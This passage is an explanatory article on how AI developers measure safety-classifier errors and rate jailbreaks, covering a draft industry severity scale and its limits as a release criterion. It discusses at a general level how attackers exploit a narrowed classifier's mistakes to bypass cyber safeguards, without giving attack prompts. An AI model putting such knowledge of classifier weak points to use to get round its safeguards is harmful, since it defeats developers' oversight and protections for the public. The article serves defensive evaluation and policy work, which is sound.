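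Anthropic published incomplete error figures for both updates to Fable 5. In June it gave a block rate for one attack but no false positive rate, and in August it reported a fall in fallbacks but no miss rate. It may well have measured the missing figures internally, but outsiders can't tell from either announcement whether the new classifier was better overall or had reduced one type of error by increasing the other.

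The August change also makes old test sets unreliable, because Anthropic changed the policy as well as the classifier. Some requests that the old constitution treated as blocked are now meant to get through. Testers have to relabel those cases before comparing the versions, or the new classifier will appear to miss requests that it correctly allowed. They also need to test the new classifier with new live attacks. A classifier that blocks almost every mention of biology is hard to fool with a harmful request disguised as a research question, because it blocks harmless research questions too. The narrower classifier has to distinguish between the two, and an attacker can exploit its mistakes.

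### Can a severity rating decide a release?

In July, the dispute over Fable 5 led Anthropic to propose a scale for rating jailbreaks. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar draft. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the draft is meant to provide a shared way to measure how serious a bypass of cyber safeguards is and to identify the weaknesses that need attention.

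The draft rates each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four scores, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

| Score | A rating of 0 | A rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | Gives about the same capability as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works across at least two unrelated types of cyber activity without redesign |
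| Ease of deployment | Needs a skilled person to steer it | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the others measure likelihood, and together they give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it limits how much the other scores can change the rating. Developers should handle a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain through their ordinary policies, since it may still be harmful. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

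Under Anthropic's version, a jailbreak with zero capability gain gets the lowest level without further scoring. If the company is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, that bypass would get the lowest level. The result would then depend entirely on one judgment, which the developer would have an interest in making. In AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and his co-authors report that developers listen to outside researchers but contest the severity of their findings and decide on their own when to fix them. A shared scale would help only if someone other than the developer scored the jailbreaks.

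A severity scale can't work as a release criterion by itself, because it rates jailbreaks that people have found. A developer who made no effort to find any could truthfully report no critical ones. The criterion would also need a minimum amount of testing and a separate limit on false positives, which the scale doesn't measure.

A bigger difficulty is that the baseline changes as existing tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have been severe, but today the same jailbreak would get a capability gain of zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, but it causes a problem for release decisions. If easily jailbroken models count as existing tools, a rival that releases a capable model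 with weak safeguards effectively lowers the standard for every developer, and a classifier that failed in January could pass in June without any improvement.

The top of the scale also rises as each generation of models becomes more capable, because a capability gain of 3 means getting roughly what the model could do without safeguards. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it has released. A jailbreak with the top score on Fable 5.1 could therefore do more damage than one with the same score on an older model.

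Ease of discovery can change even faster. If an expert finds a jailbreak after months of private work, it scores 0 for discovery. Once someone posts it online, it scores 3, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A developer who shipped because the first rating was acceptable could be over the limit a day later.

Developers could reduce these problems by setting the conditions in advance. A criterion might require 2,000 hours of attacks by paid outside testers, with no jailbreak rated high or critical left unresolved. An independent scorer would judge capability gain against a named list of models as they stood on a given date, and would assume that every jailbreak will become public. The developer would still need withheld test sets to measure the classifier's miss rate and false positive rate.

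The scale seems better suited to deciding what happens after release. A developer and a government could agree, for example, that a low rating leads to a fix in the next update, a high rating to an immediate fix, and a critical rating to suspension until the fix is ready. The argument in June would then have been about how much capability one bypass added, and the two sides could have tested that by running the same cases on other models while Fable 5 stayed online.
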